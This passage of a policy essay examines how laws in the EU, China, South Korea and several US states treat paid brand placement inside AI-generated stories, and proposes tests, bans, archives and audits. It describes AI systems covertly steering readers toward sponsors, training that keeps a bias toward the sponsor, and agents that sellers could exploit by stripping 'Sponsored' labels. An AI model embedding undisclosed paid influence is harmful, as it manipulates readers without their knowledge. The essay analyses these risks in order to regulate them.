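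The marking duty is the only part of Article 50 that EU legislators delayed. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The extension has ended, so the duty now applies equally to old and new systems.

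Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 50. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June. It covers marking by companies that provide AI systems and disclosure by companies that use them, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code, according to the Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026). Other companies have to show in other ways that they comply. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the lower of the two applies.

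The third relevant duty requires a visible label on deepfakes. It also covers AI-written text, but only if the text informs the public about a matter of public interest. The Commission's examples of text that needs no label include fantasy novels, advertising copy that makes no claims about subjects such as health or safety, and a news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. The Harbour Coffee story would need no label because it is fiction and only one person reads it.

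A video version would be more likely to need a visible label. The Commission says deepfakes can imitate consumer goods, so a realistic coffee cup that AI added to a scene might count as a deepfake. In an evidently fictional film, the company could disclose the use of AI in a way that did not spoil the viewer's enjoyment. A video that consists only of a lifelike synthetic influencer trying out a sponsored product does not qualify for this lighter treatment. Even then, the label would disclose only the use of AI, and other laws would govern disclosure of the sponsorship.

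One passage in the guidelines comes closer to covering payment. AI agents that book, buy or negotiate must disclose that they are AI and name "the person on whose behalf they are acting". If Harbour Coffee sent an agent to negotiate with a supplier, the agent would have to name the company. A story app is harder to fit into this rule, because it writes for the reader on behalf of its operator, and the sponsor only pays for a mention. The Commission doesn't discuss sponsors in this passage, but it states that consumer law applies separately, which leaves the hidden payment to the older rules on unfair practices.

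### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission announced a proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country, and add nearly twenty duties aimed at online practices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions on it.

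The proposal carries over the substance of the old directive, so it would probably keep the ban on paid editorial content that hides the payment. That would not resolve the dispute over whether a generated detective story is "editorial content in the media". Legislators could resolve it by adding one sentence that covers paid content in any medium, including text generated for one person.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call for closer study of whether the proposal strongly protects consumers from AI agents and personalised prices, and whether it is neutral between technologies. Neutrality matters because a rule written around influencers' posts or shopping pages could miss fiction. The proposal also lets the Commission add detail later through delegated acts, without a new law.

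### Labelling rules in Asia and the United States

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require more visible labels than the EU does. Services that generate text must put a notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. They must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number. The hidden label on a Harbour Coffee story would therefore identify the app but not the sponsor. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider may supply one but must keep a record for at least six months.

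South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and label what it generates. When realistic artificial video is part of an artistic work, they can label it in a way that doesn't interfere with people's enjoyment of the work. The EU has a similar rule. The South Korean government promised at least a year without fines.

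Some American states have passed narrower laws. New York requires advertisers to disclose a "synthetic performer", a computer-generated figure that seems to be a human performer but is not a recognisable real person. The rule applies only if the advertiser knows the ad contains one. A written story has no performer on screen, so Harbour Coffee would have nothing to disclose under this law. California requires companion chatbots to reveal that they are AI if a reasonable user might think they are human.

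Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots is the only one of these that deals directly with paid content in a conversation. A chatbot that offers something like therapy may not advertise a product unless it clearly identifies the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business connection. The supplier also may not use what the user types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it. The law makes exceptions for advertising the chatbot itself and for suggesting professional help.

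If Harbour Coffee paid for a therapy chatbot in Utah to tell an anxious user a calming story set in one of its shops, the chatbot's supplier would have to disclose the payment. Even with a disclosure, the supplier would break the law if it chose the café setting because the user had mentioned finding cafés comforting. The law would not cover an ordinary story app that did the same thing.

| Rule | Status | Reveals AI? | Reveals payment? | Would it cover the Harbour Coffee story? |
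|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | No | No | No, because the harm is too slight |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force since August 2026 | Yes | No | Yes, through a notice in the app and a machine-readable mark |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Not its main purpose | Probably | Uncertain |
| China's labelling measures | In force since September 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, through visible and hidden labels |
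| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Yes | No | Yes, through a notice and a label |
| New York's synthetic performer law | In force since June 2026 | Yes, in ads with such performers | No | No |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | Yes | No | Probably not, unless the app's characters act as companions |
| Utah's mental health chatbot law | In force since May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Only if a mental health chatbot told the story |

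The labelling experiments suggest that the AI labels in this table would do little against a hidden sponsor. The machine-readable marks could be more useful. Providers in the EU now have to build them, and legislators could require an extra field that names any sponsor. Browsers could then display the sponsor, and readers could choose to block sponsored stories. The marking duty does not require such a field, because the Commission is currently concerned with how content is made.

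### A test for paid influence

Qiu and Mei suggest judging such proposals by first asking whether a commercial intervention is ethically acceptable at all, then applying three practical requirements. The intervention must be identifiable, meaning users, auditors or regulators can tell that it happened and which part of the writing process it affected. It must be measurable, so that somebody can estimate how the text or the reader's behaviour would have differed without it. It must also be contestable, meaning people can discount it, opt out of it, limit it or reverse its effects.

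A notice that Harbour Coffee paid for the café scene meets the first requirement, at least for that scene. It doesn't meet the second, because the reader still doesn't know which café would have appeared without the payment. An option to turn off sponsorship would help with the third.

Measuring influence involves two separate effects, one on the text and one on the reader:

change in readers' choices = change in the share of stories with the brand × effect of reading one such story

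Suppose payment raises the share of port stories that contain Harbour Coffee from 1% to 60%. Suppose also that a reader has a 12% chance of choosing the brand after a story that mentions it and a 10% chance after any other. Payment then raises the overall chance of choosing it by 0.59 × 2, or about 1.2 percentage points, which is about 118 extra customers per 10,000 readers. The app can estimate how often the brand appears by generating stories, but it can measure the effect on readers only by comparing what they do afterwards.

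Qiu and Mei's test also covers influence that involves no payment to the platform. A coffee chain could run its own story app and fill the stories with its own shops, much as John Newbery promoted his fever powder in his own children's book. Qiu and Mei treat companies favouring their own products as a matter for competition law. But readers would lack much the same information as they do with paid placement, so companies could easily avoid a disclosure rule limited to payments.

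### The case for allowing embedded ads

Qiu and Mei accept that commercial influence can benefit users. People have limited time and attention, so a system that finds a relevant product or summarises good evidence about it can help them. In Wu and Bao's example, someone asks for the best running shoes under $100, and a new company pays for its shoes to appear in the answer beside established brands.

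That argument has some merit, because language models already tend to favour famous brands when nobody pays. Paying may be the quickest way for a small company to appear at all. The experiments on brands in fiction suggest that unfamiliar brands also have the most to gain.

The argument is much weaker for stories. Someone who asks about running shoes wants to hear about products, but someone who asks for a detective story has not asked for product recommendations. A real café might make the port more convincing, but the model can name one without payment. Harbour Coffee's payment buys something only if it changes what the model would otherwise have written.

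The remaining argument for embedded ads is financial. Sponsors could pay for free stories for people who cannot afford a subscription, and some readers would gladly accept a branded cup in the story in exchange. But sponsors would probably pay little for the few heavy users who cost an app the most. A labelled ad below the story could also raise money, so the case for embedding depends on how much more it would earn than a separate ad. No published figures seem to show that.

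### Banning or separating the ads

The simplest reform would ban companies from paying to have brands or themes included in generated text. If the ban worked, readers would not need to recognise, measure or contest paid influence. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a similar policy for Claude, and the EU already bans product placement in children's television.

A ban on what stories may contain would be very hard to defend under the US Constitution. It could also catch innocent writing, such as a story set in a real café at the reader's request. Legislators could reduce both problems by banning payment for brand mentions instead of the mentions themselves. A court might still object, but authors and apps could mention any brand as long as they weren't paid to.

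A ban limited to named brands would still allow paid framing, so any ban would need to cover paid themes too, as German broadcasting law does. Regulators would need access to contracts to enforce it.

A milder rule, separation, would require platforms to keep ads in labelled boxes apart from the generated text, as the AI companies that sell ads say they already do. The law could require a story app to finish the text before the ad auction begins. A looser version of the rule would allow Xu and colleagues' method, which inserts approved text between unchanged passages, because the platform could still mark where each ad begins and ends.

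Separating ads from generated text makes them easy to identify and ignore, but it does not guarantee that the rest of the text is free of promotion. A company could put a labelled Harbour Coffee ad under a story and also tell its model to write warmly about cafés. The rule could also miss paid retrieval. Even so, inspectors would have a clear rule to check, because any sponsor's name in the model's instructions would be a breach. They would not have to judge whether a particular sentence was promotional.

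The rule is harder to apply when one AI system reads another's output. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which AI shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" and favoured those the platform endorsed. Sellers therefore have a reason to remove the label before an agent sees it, or to buy something that looks like an endorsement. A separation rule for agents would have to require that the label stay attached as product information passes from one system to the next.

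### Private conversations and children

Wu and Bao propose letting every user choose whether a platform may use their personal data to select ads. Users who refuse would see generic ads. Utah has a stricter rule for mental health chatbots, whose suppliers cannot use the conversation to select ads even if the user agrees.

Generated text always depends on what the user has typed. An app cannot fit Harbour Coffee into a story set in a rainy port without using the request for that setting. Wu and Bao acknowledge that "targeted" advertising may therefore need a more precise definition. A workable rule could let the app use the current request to make the scene coherent, but bar it from using past stories, saved memories or guesses about the reader's personality to choose the sponsor. Utah's stricter rule makes sense where people describe their illnesses and fears.

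Limiting the data that goes into advertising may not be enough, because the ads a person sees can also reveal personal information. Qiu and Mei cite research in which language models inferred people's political affiliation, education and employment status from the ads they had been shown. An app's record of which sponsors appeared in which reader's stories would therefore need protection too. If an assistant with long-term memory stores a brand as part of what it remembers about a user, that brand can affect later answers at no further cost to the sponsor. Qiu and Mei suggest that people may need a way to reset the preferences a system has stored or shaped.

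Children need stronger protection than a choice in a settings menu, since labels barely help them recognise advertising. The EU could extend its ban on product placement in children's television to generated stories. In October 2025, US senators went further and introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

Age limits usually raise privacy problems, because a company that has to keep children out may check everyone's age. A rule on placement in stories could avoid much of this if it depended on the request. If someone asks for a bedtime story for a six-year-old, the app can leave out sponsors without knowing who typed the request. Teenagers would be harder to protect this way, because they often want the same detective stories as adults.

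### Public archives and private records

The largest platforms and search engines in the EU already have to publish archives of their ads. An archive for embedded ads would let journalists and regulators see who was paying, but it could not reproduce every story in full, because some are sexually explicit or draw on the reader's own life. Removing names would not always hide who had asked for them.

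The archive could instead publish the sponsor's instructions, the dates, the kinds of reader targeted and the number of stories affected. The app could also generate example stories from a fixed list of invented requests, so that the public could see how the instructions affected the stories. This could reveal advertisers' plans to their rivals, but rivals can already see their ordinary ads. The greater risk is that a company would choose flattering examples, so the regulator should write the requests.

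A private record could be more detailed. Wu and Bao propose one that would give each source a number between 0 and 1 for its contribution to each token. In the sentence where the detective warms her hands, Harbour Coffee's material might get a high number for the brand name and a low one for "rain". Their system would also put markers around sponsored material before passing it to the model, and check afterwards whether the text represented that material accurately.

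The numbers would be hard to trust. If Harbour Coffee's instructions make the whole scene gentler, they may have a small effect on every word. A record of the instructions would be simpler. The app would keep each paid instruction, the amount paid, the model version and the dates, and could store the stories for a shorter time or not at all. An investigator could then generate new stories under the same conditions. This would preserve evidence of the deal, though the exact sentence a reader saw might be lost.

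For investigators, this record would meet Qiu and Mei's first requirement better than a visible label could, because it would cover paid framing as well as brand names. It would not meet the requirement for readers, who would still need a label to know about the influence and be able to contest it.

### Comparing sponsored text with an unpaid baseline

To measure influence as Qiu and Mei define it, an auditor would compare stories written with and without the sponsor's instructions. The auditor could count brands, check how often the stories favour coffee over tea, and see which alternatives the sponsored versions leave out. Qiu and Mei note that most existing measures of quality detect false statements but not omissions.

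Wu and Bao propose a test of quality that an auditor could add:

quality of the text with ads ≥ α × quality of the text without ads

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much damage is acceptable. If readers rate the unsponsored stories 5.0 out of 7 on average and α is 0.95, the sponsored ones must average at least 4.75. This requirement would catch clumsy advertising but miss skilful advertising, since some of Tang's participants rated a chatbot with hidden ads as more helpful than the same chatbot without them. An audit therefore has to measure the change in the text as well as the readers' satisfaction.

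An unpaid baseline is not neutral, and small changes to a request can alter the model's choices, so Qiu and Mei regard how to define a robust baseline as an open problem. To measure paid influence, though, an auditor only needs to compare two versions that are identical except for the payment, because a bias that affects both equally largely cancels out.

Training can distort this comparison. AI companies use people's reactions to improve their models, and Wu and Bao warn that a model trained on reactions to sponsored text may keep favouring the sponsor. Suppose Harbour Coffee originally appeared in 1% of port stories, but after such training appears in 30% without instructions and 60% with them. An audit would report an influence of 30 percentage points, although the true figure is 59. Deleting the ads from the training data would leave readers' comments referring to text that is no longer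 there. The app's developer could instead leave sponsored stories out of training, or keep a copy of the model from before this training for audits.

Outsiders could attempt a rougher audit without the company's help. Wu and Bao suggest sending the same request from accounts with different locations or invented personalities, then checking which parts of the response change with the account. In an answer about running shoes, a brand that appears only for some users may be an ad. This works less well for fiction, where plots and settings vary anyway, and it fails if one sponsor has paid to reach every user.

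A full audit therefore requires the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. Small developers could reasonably object to the burden, although generating a few hundred stories costs little. An independent auditor with access to the instructions would cost more, but a regulator could limit that expense by inspecting a random sample of apps each year.
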